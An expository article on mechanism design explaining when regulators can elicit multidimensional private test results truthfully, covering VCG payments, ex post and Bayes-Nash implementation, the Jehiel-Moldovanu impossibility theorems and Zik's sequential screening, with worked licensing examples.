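# Eliciting multidimensional test results truthfully: impossibility theorems, exceptions and AI regulation

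## Private test results, decision rules and kinds of truthful reporting

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. For example, a government selling radio spectrum would like the licences to go to the firms that can use them best, but only the firms know their costs and plans. The field took its name after papers the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973, according to Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*. Those papers introduced incentive compatibility, which means roughly that people do best under the rules by telling the truth.

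Private information often consists of several separate items. A chemical company may know from its own tests how toxic a product is and how long it persists in soil. An AI developer may have one score for how often a model gives dangerous instructions and another for how well it resists tampering. A regulator who must grant or refuse a licence sees neither figure and can only ask. Whether fees, fines and subsidies can make honest answers the company's best choice depends largely on how many figures there are. When one company's results matter to others, economists have found workable schemes for a single figure per company, but they have proved that no scheme exists in broad classes of cases with two or more.

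### The model and the revelation principle

Most of the theorems use a model that Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, set out in general form. There are several agents and a finite list of alternatives, such as "grant", "grant with conditions" and "refuse". Each agent $i$ privately observes a signal $s_i$, also called its type, which may be a list of numbers. Write $s$ for everybody's signals together and $s_{-i}$ for those of everyone except $i$. If the designer chooses alternative $k$ and pays agent $i$ a transfer $t_i$ (negative for a fee or a fine), the agent's utility is

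$$v_i(k, s) + t_i .$$

Money simply adds to the value of the alternative, so a fine of 5 hurts equally whether the licence comes through or not.

A decision rule maps everyone's reported signals to an alternative. A mechanism is a decision rule together with its transfers. Jehiel and Moldovanu's own application is the sale of third-generation mobile licences in Europe, where each firm had private estimates of network requirements, future demand, operating costs and technology, so no single number would have summed up what it knew.

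Real institutions rarely ask people for their signals outright. They take bids, run several rounds of questions or offer a menu of contracts. The revelation principle, which economists worked out in the 1970s, lets theorists ignore this variety. Suppose that a mechanism has an equilibrium, a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour, and that an agent with signal $s_i$ sends the message $m(s_i)$ in that equilibrium. The designer can instead ask for $s_i$ directly and send $m(s_i)$ on the agent's behalf. An agent who could gain by misreporting its signal could already have gained in the original mechanism by sending the message meant for a different signal, which equilibrium rules out. So if an impossibility theorem shows that no direct mechanism makes honesty optimal for a given decision rule, no auction, questionnaire or negotiation can implement that rule in equilibrium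 either.

The principle guarantees that honesty is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but there may be others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example with two agents, each of whom has one of two equally likely signals. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is lying by both. Whitmeyer proves that a designer can rely on the principle in every environment only by assuming that the agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. However, with private values (defined below), statistically independent signals and no limit on payments, a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honesty can come arbitrarily close to the original result. The principle also assumes that agents maximise expected utility. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic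 Agents* (2021) gives a counterexample for agents who distort probabilities in the way psychologists have described.

### Whose signals matter to whom

Values are private when an agent's value for every alternative depends only on its own signal, so that $v_i(k, s)$ reduces to $v_i(k, s_i)$. They are interdependent when they also depend on other agents' signals. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, gives a simple mixed case. A buyer's value for an object is the sum of a personal part and a part common to all buyers, and the buyer has a separate estimate of each. Only the estimate of the common part would help rivals value the object.

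An allocative externality, where an agent cares what the others receive, can occur with either private or interdependent values. For example, a firm may lose money when a particular rival wins a patent. Values are private if the firm knows how large that loss would be, but interdependent if only the rival knows, because the loss depends on the rival's production costs. Safety tests will often resemble the interdependent case, since a company learns from the result how much harm its product may do to somebody else.

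### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Under private values there is a general recipe for honesty. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it between 1961 and 1973, and economists call it VCG after them. The designer collects the reports and picks the alternative $k^*$ with the highest total value. Agent $i$ then receives

$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k^*, s_j) \; - \; \max_k \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k, s_j).$$

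The first sum is the total value the other agents get from the chosen alternative. The second is the most they could have got if the designer had ignored agent $i$. The difference is zero or negative, so agent $i$ pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value.

Suppose a factory would gain 9 from opening, while its two neighbours would lose 4 and 3. The total is 2, so the factory opens. If the designer had ignored the factory's gain, the factory would have stayed shut and the neighbours would have avoided a combined loss of 7. The factory therefore pays 7 and keeps a net gain of 2. The neighbours pay nothing because neither one's report changed the decision. If the factory's true gain were only 6, it would stay shut and pay nothing by reporting honestly. If it exaggerated enough to open, it would pay 7 for a gain of 6.

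In general, an agent's own value plus its transfer equals the total value to everybody minus a term that the agent cannot influence. The agent therefore wants the largest possible total. The designer already picks the alternative with the largest total according to the reports, so the agent can do no better than report truthfully. This holds however long the list $s_i$ is, so a company with twenty private test results has the same reason to be honest as a company with one. Jehiel and Moldovanu stress that allocative externalities do not undermine this result either.

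*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) reviews results on the uniqueness of these payments. If the set of possible signals is connected, meaning roughly that it has no gaps, every mechanism that always picks the best alternative and makes honesty optimal uses these payments, apart from an added amount that does not depend on the agent's own report.

The argument fails when values are interdependent. Suppose the first neighbour's loss of 4 depends on an emissions test that only the factory has seen, and a clean result would have meant a loss of 1. The factory can cut its payment from 7 to 4 by falsely reporting a clean result, because the term for the other agents' values now depends on the factory's own report.

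### Four standards of honesty

Implementing a decision rule means finding transfers, and if necessary a set of messages, under which the agents' best behaviour produces the decisions the rule prescribes. Economists use several standards for "best", and the four below are ordered from most to least demanding.

Dominant-strategy implementation requires honesty to be best for each agent whatever the others report, true or false. VCG meets this standard under private values.

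Ex post implementation requires honesty to be best for every possible realisation of the others' signals, provided that the others report honestly. For a decision rule $f$, every list of signals $s$ and every false report $r_i$,

$$v_i(f(s), s) + t_i(s) \;\geq\; v_i(f(r_i, s_{-i}), s) + t_i(r_i, s_{-i}).$$

Under ex post implementation, an agent who learned everyone else's signals before reporting would still tell the truth, provided the others report truthfully. This condition matters when values are interdependent, because one agent's lie can lead the designer to the wrong alternative, and a second agent's lie might then correct the error. The condition is unnecessary under private values, because other agents' reports affect an agent only through the decision and the transfer, and the ex post incentive inequality already covers every combination of signals they could report. Ex post and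 dominant-strategy implementation therefore coincide under private values.

*Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem* (Green and Laffont, 1987) introduced posterior implementation, which requires an agent's behaviour to remain optimal after it has seen whatever the mechanism makes public. Green and Laffont had in mind two parties who talk informally about a joint venture before signing anything. Each learns something from what the other says, and both must still want to sign. If the mechanism makes all the signals public, the requirement is the same as the ex post one, and if it discloses nothing, the requirement is the Bayes-Nash standard described below.

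Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, describe an auction that lies strictly in between. Each of two bidders has a signal made up of two numbers, $p$ and $c$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The object is worth a bidder's own $p$ plus the product of the two bidders' $c$'s. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. In equilibrium, bids between 0.5 and 1 follow the formula $p + c/2$. Suppose the first bidder has $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, and so bids 0.9, while the second has $p = 0.45$ and $c = 1$, and so bids 0.95. The first bidder loses. It can infer from the published bid of 0.95 only that the rival's $c$ is 0.5 on average, so it values the object at 0.9 and is content to have lost. If it had seen the rival's actual $c$, it would have valued the object at 1.3 and wished it had bid more.

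The revelation principle fails for this standard because full honest reports would reveal too much to the agents. Green and Laffont therefore work with messages much coarser than the signals behind them. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) shows that a mechanism with several stages is proof against leaked reports exactly when it meets a sequential version of the posterior standard.

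Bayes-Nash implementation, the weakest of the four, requires the ex post inequality to hold only in expectation. If the others report honestly, honesty must be the agent's best choice on average, given its beliefs about their signals. The agent may well regret its honesty once it learns those signals.

### Why robustness leads to the ex post standard

A designer who settles for the Bayes-Nash standard has to know what each agent believes, because the transfers must outweigh the gains from lying on average under those beliefs. Regulators seldom know what one company thinks about another's unpublished tests. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris dropped the assumption that the designer knows the agents' beliefs and required honesty to be an equilibrium whatever the agents believe, including about one another's beliefs. They proved that in a large class of environments a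 decision rule meets this requirement exactly when it is ex post implementable.

Jehiel and Moldovanu give the intuition. If honesty is best under every belief, it must be best for an agent who is certain that the others' signals take a particular value. Applying this to each possible value gives the ex post inequality for every realisation. Conversely, an inequality that holds for every realisation also holds when averaged over realisations with any weights, and so under any belief.

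The class covers any single-valued decision rule, and also the model above when nothing restricts the transfers. Bergemann and Morris found that the equivalence can fail when the transfers must balance, so a regulator who must return all the fines to the industry cannot assume it holds. Some specialists, including Jehiel and Moldovanu, also doubt that the ex post standard is the right way to express robustness. Jehiel and Moldovanu's reason is a theorem published in 2006, which rules out ex post implementation of almost every decision rule that uses the reports once two agents hold two-dimensional signals and values are interdependent. Their objection concerns the standard's usefulness and does not affect the link between ex post implementation and independence from beliefs.

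"Ex post" in the definition above means that the agent would still report honestly if it knew the others' signals. It does not mean waiting for outcomes, and the designer can fix the decision and the payments at the same time. In 2004 Claudio Mezzetti proposed a separate mechanism in which payments are settled after outcomes are observed. In the factory example, payments would be made after the factory opens and the neighbours find out what they have actually lost. The designer then has information that was in nobody's signal at the start, and results about one kind of mechanism do not carry over to the other.

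### Two results written as one number

If problems start with the second dimension, one possible workaround is to combine two test results into one number. For scores with two decimal places each, alternating the digits turns 0.39 and 0.99 into 0.3999, from which anyone can recover both scores.

Bikhchandani addresses this idea in a footnote. The coding is legitimate, but the agent's value no longer changes continuously with the number and can fall as the number rises. Suppose a licence is worth the sum of the two scores. The code 0.3999 stands for scores of 0.39 and 0.99, so the licence is worth 1.38. The next code, 0.4000, stands for scores of 0.40 and 0.00, so the value drops to 0.40. The positive theorems about one-dimensional signals usually assume that a higher signal is better news or that values change continuously with it, so a regulator who asked for the coded number could not use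 them.

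## One firm with two test results and one licence

Two test results are enough to prevent honest reporting, even with one firm and a regulator that only has to grant or refuse a licence. Boaz Zik analyses this case in the working paper *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities*, published as *Efficient sequential screening with informational externalities* (2022). A single firm has no other agents' signals to be uncertain about, so dominant-strategy, ex post and Bayes-Nash implementation are equivalent. The regulator therefore gains nothing by accepting a weaker standard of honesty.

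Suppose a firm has tested a new product for usefulness, $p$, and harm, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The firm bears a fifth of the harm itself, perhaps through lawsuits, so it values the licence at $p - 0.2h$. The public bears the other $0.8h$, which makes the licence worth $p - h$ to society as a whole. The regulator wants to grant the licence whenever $p$ exceeds $h$, but only the firm knows either number. The applicant might be like firm A or like firm B:

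| | Usefulness $p$ | Harm $h$ | Value to the firm | Value to society | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.1 | grant |
| Firm B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.1 | refuse |

Firm A will pay at most 0.42 for a licence and firm B will pay up to 0.62, so B would also pay any fee that A would pay. Making the fee depend on the reported harm does not help. If the regulator charged 0.8 times the reported harm, every applicant would report zero.

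### Why the decision can depend only on the firm's own value

Zik's Claim 1 generalises this. All reports that lead to a licence must cost the same, because otherwise the firm would always send the cheapest one. The same holds for reports that lead to a refusal. The firm therefore faces only two charges, $m_1$ with a licence and $m_0$ without, however long the questionnaire is.

Take a firm that gets the licence under honest reporting and values it at $v$. It must not prefer a refusal, so

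$$v - m_1 \geq -m_0 .$$

Now take a firm that honest reporting leaves without a licence and that values it at $v'$. It must not prefer to be licensed, so

$$v' - m_1 \leq -m_0 .$$

Together these give $v \geq m_1 - m_0 \geq v'$. The regulator therefore licenses every firm that values the licence at more than $m_1 - m_0$ and refuses every firm that values it at less. Only firms exactly at this cut-off can be either licensed or refused. Conversely, a regulator can implement any cut-off by charging that amount for a licence and nothing for a refusal.

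Lotteries do not change this. A firm that values the licence at $v$ values a 30% chance of it at $0.3v$, so two firms with the same $v$ rank all possible offers the same way, whatever their individual test results.

In the running example, firms with $(p, h)$ equal to $(0.4, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ all value the licence at 0.4. Society would gain 0.4 from licensing the first, break even on the second and lose 0.4 on the third, but the regulator has to treat them alike. The ideal rule's border is the line $p = h$, along which the firm's value is $0.8h$ and runs from 0 to 0.8. A fee can reproduce the rule only if the firm's value is constant along the border. It would be constant if the firm bore all the harm, but not under almost any other division of the harm. Eric Maskin made a related observation about auctions in 1992.

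A single fee can still benefit society. Suppose $p$ and $h$ are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best fee is then 0.4, which is also the average harm to the public. Zik's appendix shows that the best fee is the one at which licensing the firms just willing to pay it neither helps nor hurts society on average. At 0.4, half of all applicants get a licence, the same share as under the ideal rule, but one applicant in five gets the wrong decision. Society gains 0.14 per applicant on average, compared with 0.167 under the ideal rule and 0.06 if licences were free.

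The same difficulty arises with more alternatives. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2003), in *The Design of an Efficient Private Industry*, consider a government that can license one firm, its rival or both. Suppose only the first firm has private information, about its fixed and marginal costs. Any mechanism then amounts to setting a charge for each alternative and letting that firm choose. At the border between the costs that lead it to choose monopoly and those that lead it to choose duopoly, the firm must be indifferent, so its extra profit from having the market to itself must equal the fixed difference between the two charges. The efficient border also depends on the rival's profit and on consumer surplus (what buyers gain beyond the price they pay). For almost all profit functions the two borders differ, so the mechanism licenses too few firms for some costs and too many for others.

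To set the fee of 0.4, the regulator also had to know the joint distribution of usefulness and harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies what a regulator should do without that knowledge. In Kang's model, people differ in how much they want a good, such as a vaccine, and in how much their use of it affects others. The effect on others does not change a person's own reasons for buying, so no scheme can use people's reports of it, and the regulator must infer it from willingness to pay. Kang shows that a regulator who knows only the average effect, and who wants to make the worst case as good as possible, should control quantities. If the good is harmful and each person buys one unit or none, the regulator should either ban it or not intervene. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator also knows whether the people who want the good most tend to do more or less harm.

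### A menu of prices between the two tests

All this assumes that the firm knows both results before it deals with the regulator. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that spreading the procedure over several rounds makes no difference unless the firm learns more along the way. Zik uses this exception. The firm runs one test, chooses from a menu of licence prices, runs the other test and then decides whether to buy at the price it chose. Each price comes with an upfront charge, which the firm pays whether or not it buys.

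Economists call such schemes sequential screening, and they are common in commerce. Gao (2025), in *Dynamic Decoupling in Multidimensional Screening*, mentions airlines that charge more for a refundable ticket and Costco's more expensive membership, which gives cash back on later purchases. Most of the literature, including Gao's paper, is about how a seller can make the most money this way. Zik instead studies when such schemes lead to the right decision.

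The menu works because a firm with a good result from its first test is more likely to end up buying the licence, so a price cut is worth more to it. The regulator can therefore charge more upfront for lower prices and have the firms with better early results choose them. It can't induce those firms to choose higher prices than firms with worse results do.

To state Zik's condition, write $x$ for the earlier result and $y$ for the later one, scaled so that higher numbers are better for both the firm and society. (For harm, $x$ would be $1 - h$.) Let $v(x, y)$ be the firm's value for the licence and $w(x, y)$ society's. Zik assumes that a better $x$ makes a good $y$ more likely, or that the two are independent. The efficient decision is then implementable exactly when, everywhere on its border,

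$$\frac{\partial v / \partial x}{\partial v / \partial y} \;\leq\; \frac{\partial w / \partial x}{\partial w / \partial y} .$$

The left side measures how much the earlier result matters to the firm relative to the later one, and the right side measures the same for society. So the first test should be the one that matters relatively more to society than to the firm. When the condition holds, the firm's value at the border falls or stays the same as $x$ improves. The licence price must equal that value, so firms with better early results get the same or lower prices, which is the only order that a menu can produce.

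Zik's main example is a government deciding whether to keep a plant or sell it to a firm that would then have a monopoly. The firm can run one test that reveals its marginal cost (the cost of each extra unit) and another for its fixed cost. A lower fixed cost benefits only the firm, but a lower marginal cost also benefits consumers because the monopolist will charge less, so the marginal-cost test should come first. The government should sell if the firm's profit plus the consumer surplus exceeds the value of keeping the plant. It knows the demand curve, so it can work out the consumer surplus from the marginal cost alone. It then sets a price equal to the value of keeping the plant minus that surplus, and the firm buys exactly when the sale is efficient. A firm with a low marginal cost gets a low price and is also the most willing to pay upfront for a low price.

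If the fixed-cost test came first, the menu would be useless. Efficiency would then call for higher prices for firms with better early results, and incentives rule that out. Zik proves that in such cases the best the government can do is to offer everyone the same price, so it does no better than if the firm had known both results from the start. (The proof covers schemes without lotteries.)

Often a designer can choose the order of the tests. Suppose a board wants to pick the more profitable of two projects, and the chief executive, who will test both, always prefers project *a* but also cares about profits. The board should have *b* tested first if the executive's satisfaction rises faster with the profits of *a* than with those of *b*, and *a* first if it rises more slowly. In Zik's version of this problem, one of the two orders always works, whereas waiting until both tests are done to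 ask the executive almost never does.

These results cover two alternatives and two stages. Zik notes that with more of either, firms usually disagree on how to rank the menu's options, and the known conditions for honesty become hard to check.

### Solving the running example

In the running example, the firm gives harm one fifth as much weight as usefulness, and society gives them equal weight. If the harm test comes first, the two sides of Zik's condition are 0.2 and 1, so the condition holds. If the usefulness test came first, they would be 5 and 1, and the condition would fail.

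So let the firm measure $h$ first. The right licence price is $C = 0.8h$, because the firm then buys when $p - 0.2h \geq 0.8h$, which is the same as $p \geq h$. This is also the harm to the public, which a regulator could simply charge for if it were able to wait and measure it. Here the regulator cannot see $h$ and has to get the firm to choose this price of its own accord. Suppose again that $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever $h$ is, and let the menu contain every price from 0 to 0.8, with the upfront charge

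$$e(C) = 0.4 - C + 0.625\,C^2 .$$

A firm with harm $h$ that has chosen price $C$ will buy if $p$ turns out to be at least $C + 0.2h$. Before the usefulness test, its expected gain is

$$\int_{C + 0.2h}^{1} (p - 0.2h - C)\, dp \; - \; e(C) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2h - C)^2 - e(C) .$$

The derivative of this gain with respect to $C$ is

$$-(1 - 0.2h - C) + 1 - 1.25\,C \;=\; 0.2h - 0.25\,C ,$$

which is zero at $C = 0.8h$. The second derivative is −0.25, so this is a maximum and the firm does best by choosing the price meant for it. At that price its expected gain is $0.1(1-h)^2$, which is never negative, so every firm is willing to take part.

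Firm A, with harm 0.4, pays 0.144 upfront for the right to buy the licence at 0.32. It then learns that its usefulness is 0.5, values the licence at 0.42 and buys it. Firm B, with harm 0.9, pays only 0.004 upfront for the right to buy at 0.72. It then learns that its usefulness is 0.8, values the licence at 0.62 and does not buy it. If B had chosen A's option instead, its expected loss would have been 0.019, because the extra 0.14 upfront outweighs the benefit of the lower price.

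Firm A pays 0.464 in total for a licence worth 0.42. It expected to gain 0.036 when it chose, but it loses 0.044. If the law let firms withdraw and reclaim the upfront charge, they would care only about the total, $C + e(C) = 0.4 + 0.625\,C^2$. Every firm would choose a price of zero, and the menu would shrink to a single fee of 0.4. To ensure that no firm ever lost money, the regulator would have to lower all the upfront charges by 0.4, which would mean paying the makers of the most harmful products 0.4 just for taking part.

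The scheme also depends on the firm bearing some of the harm. Suppose instead that dangerous features made the product more profitable, so that the firm valued the licence at $p + 0.2h$. The right price would be $1.2h$, still higher for more harmful products. But the makers of more harmful products would be the most likely to buy the licence, and so would be willing to pay the most upfront for a low price. No set of upfront charges could get them to choose the high prices.

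### If the firm secretly runs both tests first

Suppose firm B has already run both tests when it sees the menu. It knows it wants the licence, so it chooses the option with the lowest total cost, which has a price of zero and an upfront charge of 0.4, and gains 0.22. If firm A also knew both results, it would choose the same option and gain 0.02. A firm that values the licence at less than 0.4 would not buy. The menu is again equivalent to a single fee of 0.4, and one applicant in five gets the wrong decision, as Claim 1 requires for firms that know everything at the start.

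The firm has a strong incentive to run the usefulness test early. Doing so raises its expected gain by 0.08 to 0.10, depending on its harm result, while an honest firm's total expected gain is at most 0.10. Since the firm will run the test anyway, running it sooner may cost almost nothing.

Contracts can sometimes remove this temptation. In 1992 Jacques Crémer and Fahad Khalil studied a buyer ordering parts from a supplier who will learn its production costs after signing but can pay to learn them before. They found that the buyer always does best with a contract that gives the supplier no reason to investigate early. *Gathering imperfect information before signing a contract* (Terstiege 2016) shows that if early investigation gives only a rough forecast of costs, the buyer deters it only when it is expensive enough, and otherwise prefers to let the supplier investigate and choose from a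 menu of contracts.

In a contract designed to deter early investigation, the supplier can use its findings only to refuse a losing deal, so the buyer can remove the motive to investigate by ensuring that signing never leads to an expected loss. That remedy doesn't work for the licence menu, because the firm uses its early knowledge to pick a different option, and lowering all the upfront charges by the same amount doesn't change that choice. The regulator can't adjust the charges separately either, because the first-order condition fixes the differences between them.

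Even partial knowledge of usefulness can upset the scheme. A firm with harm 0.9 that has learnt only that its usefulness is above 0.5 would do best to take the zero-price option. It would then put the product on the market even if usefulness turned out to be 0.6. The regulator also has to know what the firm expects from the later test, because the charges above are right only if $p$ is uniform. Zik acknowledges in the working paper that this makes the sequential scheme less robust than ex post implementation in a single stage, which needs no knowledge of the distribution. The scheme is therefore best suited to tests that a firm cannot run on its own, such as a field trial that needs the regulator's permit.

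## Several agents and the most efficient decision

When several firms hold test results, a firm usually cannot tell which decision its report will lead to, because the decision also depends on results it has not seen. The Bayes-Nash standard is then easier to meet than the ex post one, because it requires honesty to be best only on average. But *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proved that even this standard almost always rules out the efficient decision, the one with the highest total value to all agents.

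Jehiel and Moldovanu assume that each agent's signal is statistically independent of the others' and that values are linear, so that every extra point on a test adds a fixed amount to each agent's value for an alternative. Everyone knows these amounts. The designer can make transfers of any size, need not balance them, and may leave agents worse off than if they had not taken part. Any scheme that is impossible under these loose constraints is also impossible under stricter ones. They call independence their most restrictive assumption, and a later section covers payments that exploit correlated signals.

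### How an honest agent's payoff varies with its results

Take one agent that has a test result $x_k$ for each alternative $k$. The result adds $a_k x_k$ to the agent's own value for that alternative. If the agent reports $r$ and the others are honest, the designer will choose alternative $k$ with some probability $q_k(r)$, and the agent's expected payoff is

$$U(r, x) = \sum_k a_k x_k \, q_k(r) + z(r) .$$

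The last term, $z(r)$, contains the expected transfer and the average amount that the others' results add to the agent's value. Because signals are independent, the agent learns nothing about the others' results from its own true results, so $q_k$ and $z$ depend only on the report.

For any given report, the payoff is a linear function of the true results $x$. An agent that picks its best report therefore gets the maximum of many linear functions, and such a maximum is always convex. Call it $V(x)$. If honesty is optimal, the slope of $V$ at $x$ is the slope of the linear function that belongs to the honest report:

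$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_k} = a_k \, q_k(x) .$$

An extra point on $x_k$ is worth $a_k$ to the agent if the designer chooses $k$, which happens with probability $q_k$. The accompanying change in the report has no marginal effect on the agent's payoff, because the report was already the best one.

The probabilities, each multiplied by the agent's own weight $a_k$, thus form the gradient of a single function. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained is the same by every path. The mathematical counterpart is that the order of differentiation does not matter, so for every pair of alternatives $k$ and $l$

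$$a_k \frac{\partial q_k}{\partial x_l} = a_l \frac{\partial q_l}{\partial x_k} .$$

Honesty also requires that the probability of an alternative tends to rise as the results in its favour improve. If the probabilities meet both conditions, suitable transfers exist.

### Information that matters only to others

Suppose the agent also knows something, $y$, that affects other agents' values but not its own. Then $y$ does not appear in the payoff formula, so neither $V$ nor its slopes can vary with $y$. The probability of any alternative in which the agent has a stake therefore cannot depend on $y$.

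This gives the first impossibility theorem. No mechanism implements the efficient rule if an agent has a stake in an alternative and separately knows something that affects only other people's value for it, and that knowledge can change the efficient decision. A firm is in this position if it knows how much its product would harm the neighbours but would bear none of the harm itself. The theorem requires the stake, because an adviser who did not care about the decision and received a flat fee would have no reason to lie.

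The theorem also covers cases where both results do matter to their owner. Eric Maskin discovered this in 1992 for auctions, using the ex post standard, and Jehiel and Moldovanu extended it to the Bayes-Nash standard. Suppose two firms compete for a licence. Each has an estimate $p$ of advantages that only it would enjoy and an estimate $c$ of something that matters to both, such as part of the demand. The licence is worth

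$$v_1 = p_1 + c_1 + c_2 , \qquad v_2 = p_2 + c_1 + c_2 .$$

Now describe each firm's information differently, by $g = p + c$ and $c$. Anyone who knows $g$ and $c$ can recover $p$, so nothing is lost. The values become

$$v_1 = g_1 + c_2 , \qquad v_2 = g_2 + c_1 .$$

In this description $c_1$ affects only the second firm, but it also affects the efficient decision. The common parts of the two values cancel, so the licence should go to the firm with the higher $p = g - c$.

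For example, the first firm might have $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$, or $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$. If its rival's $p$ is 0.4, the first firm should win in the first case and lose in the second. But $g$ is 0.8 in both cases, so the firm's ranking of all possible bids is the same in both, and it has no reason to bid differently.

A designer can make the firm indifferent between two bids and rely on it to pick the efficient one only at exceptional values of $g$. The firm's payoff is a convex function of $g$ whose slope is the probability of winning. A convex function has a single slope almost everywhere, so two firms with the same $g$ almost always have the same chance of winning.

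The impossibility remains even if the rival's estimate has little effect on a firm's value, so that $v_1 = p_1 + c_1 + b c_2$ with $b$ close to zero, and likewise for the second firm. But the loss in efficiency is then small. If all estimates lie between 0 and 1 and the designer gives the licence to the firm with the higher $g$, the firm with the lower value wins only when the two values differ by less than $b$.

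### One result for each alternative

In the licence auction, each firm has two results that bear on the same alternative, and the designer has only one payment per alternative to elicit both. The main theorem of Jehiel and Moldovanu shows that the problem remains even when each agent has just one result for each alternative.

Suppose a government will adopt one of two designs, A or B, as an industry standard, and two firms have each tested both. Design A is the same for everyone, so each firm's value for it is the sum of the two firms' results. Design B has to be adapted to each firm's products, so each firm's value for it is its own result. All results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

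The first firm might have results of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, or 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. In both cases its own results favour B by 0.4, so it ranks all reports the same way. But its result for A counts twice in the total, so the efficient rule chooses A with probability 60% in the first case and 80% in the second.

The mountain comparison shows the same contradiction. As the firm's results improve from the first pair to the second, its payoff under the efficient rule must rise by the sum of the slopes $a_k q_k$ along the way. That sum is 0.365 if the result for A improves first and then the result for B, but 0.440 if B improves first. No payoff function can satisfy both requirements, so no transfers can make honesty optimal.

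For the general condition, let $A_k$ be the total weight of the agent's result $x_k$ in everybody's value for alternative $k$, including the agent's own. In their 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu give a short proof. Imagine that every agent cared about the total value instead of its own. All of them would then report honestly under the efficient rule without any transfers, so the efficient probabilities must satisfy the equation for cross-derivatives with the weights $A_k$:

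$$A_k \frac{\partial q_k}{\partial x_l} = A_l \frac{\partial q_l}{\partial x_k} .$$

If a mechanism is to implement the efficient rule for the real agents, the same probabilities must also satisfy the equation with the agent's own weights $a_k$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{a_k}{a_l} = \frac{A_k}{A_l} .$$

This is the congruence condition. It must hold for any two alternatives that both have a chance of being efficient over some range of the agent's results. As in Zik's condition on the order of two tests, the left side compares how much the two results matter to the agent, and the right side compares how much they matter to society. Here, however, the two sides must be equal. In the example of the two designs, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the condition fails.

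The condition holds when values are private, because $A_k$ then equals $a_k$. It also holds when each result matters equally to everyone, or more generally when $A_k$ is the same multiple of $a_k$ for every alternative. Otherwise the two ratios can agree only by coincidence, which would have probability zero if the weights were drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Efficient implementation is generically impossible in this sense.

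The impossibility does not depend on linearity, which only makes the formula simpler. With other valuation functions, a similar condition on averages of the private and social rates has to hold at every point. One agent with two results is enough for the impossibility to arise. Jehiel and Moldovanu apply this to auctions of several different objects. If bidders' signals are independent and their values interdependent, then in general no auction is efficient, even one that accepts bids on packages. The main exceptions are sales that split into a separate auction for each object, where each bidder has only one relevant result per object.

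### One result for each agent

If each agent has only a single result, there are no cross-derivatives to equate, and only the requirement that probabilities move in the right direction remains. Let $a_k$ now be the weight of the agent's one result in its own value for alternative $k$, and $A_k$ the weight in the total. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the efficient rule is implementable if, for each agent and every pair of alternatives,

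$$a_k > a_l \quad \text{implies} \quad A_k > A_l .$$

The private and social weights only need to rank the alternatives in the same order. A small change in the weights leaves a ranking intact, but it would almost always break the equality that the congruence condition requires.

Economists call conditions of this kind single crossing. In *Efficient Auctions*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2000) require, for an auction of one object, that a bidder's result affects that bidder's own value more than it affects a rival's, at least where the two bidders are tied for the highest value.

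The transfers adapt the VCG idea. Hold the other agents' reports fixed and let agent $i$'s reported result rise. The efficient alternative then moves up the ranking, from alternatives where the result matters little to agent $i$ to those where it matters more. Number the alternatives in that order, and let $s^*$ be the list of signals at which the efficient choice switches from $k$ to $k+1$. The agent's transfer changes at that point by

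$$t_i^{k+1} - t_i^{k} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ v_j(k+1, s^*) - v_j(k, s^*) \right] ,$$

which is what the others gain or lose from the switch. VCG would calculate this effect at the reported result, and that is why the factory with the secret emissions test could cut its payment by lying. Here the designer calculates it at the switching point, so the report affects the transfer only through the decision. At $s^*$ the two alternatives have the same total value, which makes the agent exactly indifferent between them. With a better result it prefers $k+1$, and with a worse one it prefers $k$, as efficiency requires.

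An example from Dasgupta and Maskin shows how the payment works and how single crossing can fail. Two companies want to drill for oil on the same land, and oil sells for 4 a unit. The first company has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, so $s$ units of oil are worth $2s - 1$ to it. The second has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit, so they are worth $3s - 2$ to it. The first company should drill if there are between 0.5 and 1 units, and the second if there are more than 1.

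Suppose the second company has privately tested the land. The efficient choice switches at $s = 1$, where the land is worth 1 to the first company, so the government charges the second company 1. The second company will pay this price exactly when $3s - 2$ is at least 1, or equivalently when $s$ is at least 1.

Dasgupta and Maskin consider the case where the first company ran the test. A better result then raises the land's value to that company but raises its value to the rival by more. If the first company could otherwise have the land for free, the government would have to pay it at least 1.4 to give up land with 1.2 units of oil, because that is what it would gain from drilling. But a company that had found only 0.8 units would gain just 0.6 from drilling, so it would take the payment too. The government therefore cannot get the company to drill when there is little oil and stand aside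 when there is a lot.

When single crossing holds, these transfers do not depend on the distribution of signals, and honesty is optimal ex post, even if the signals are correlated. But the designer must know how each result affects everyone's value, which is hard for a regulator to know. An auction can sometimes be efficient even if the designer lacks this knowledge. Maskin showed in 1992 that, with two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is efficient under single crossing. *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* uses his result to sell several units through many single-unit auctions.

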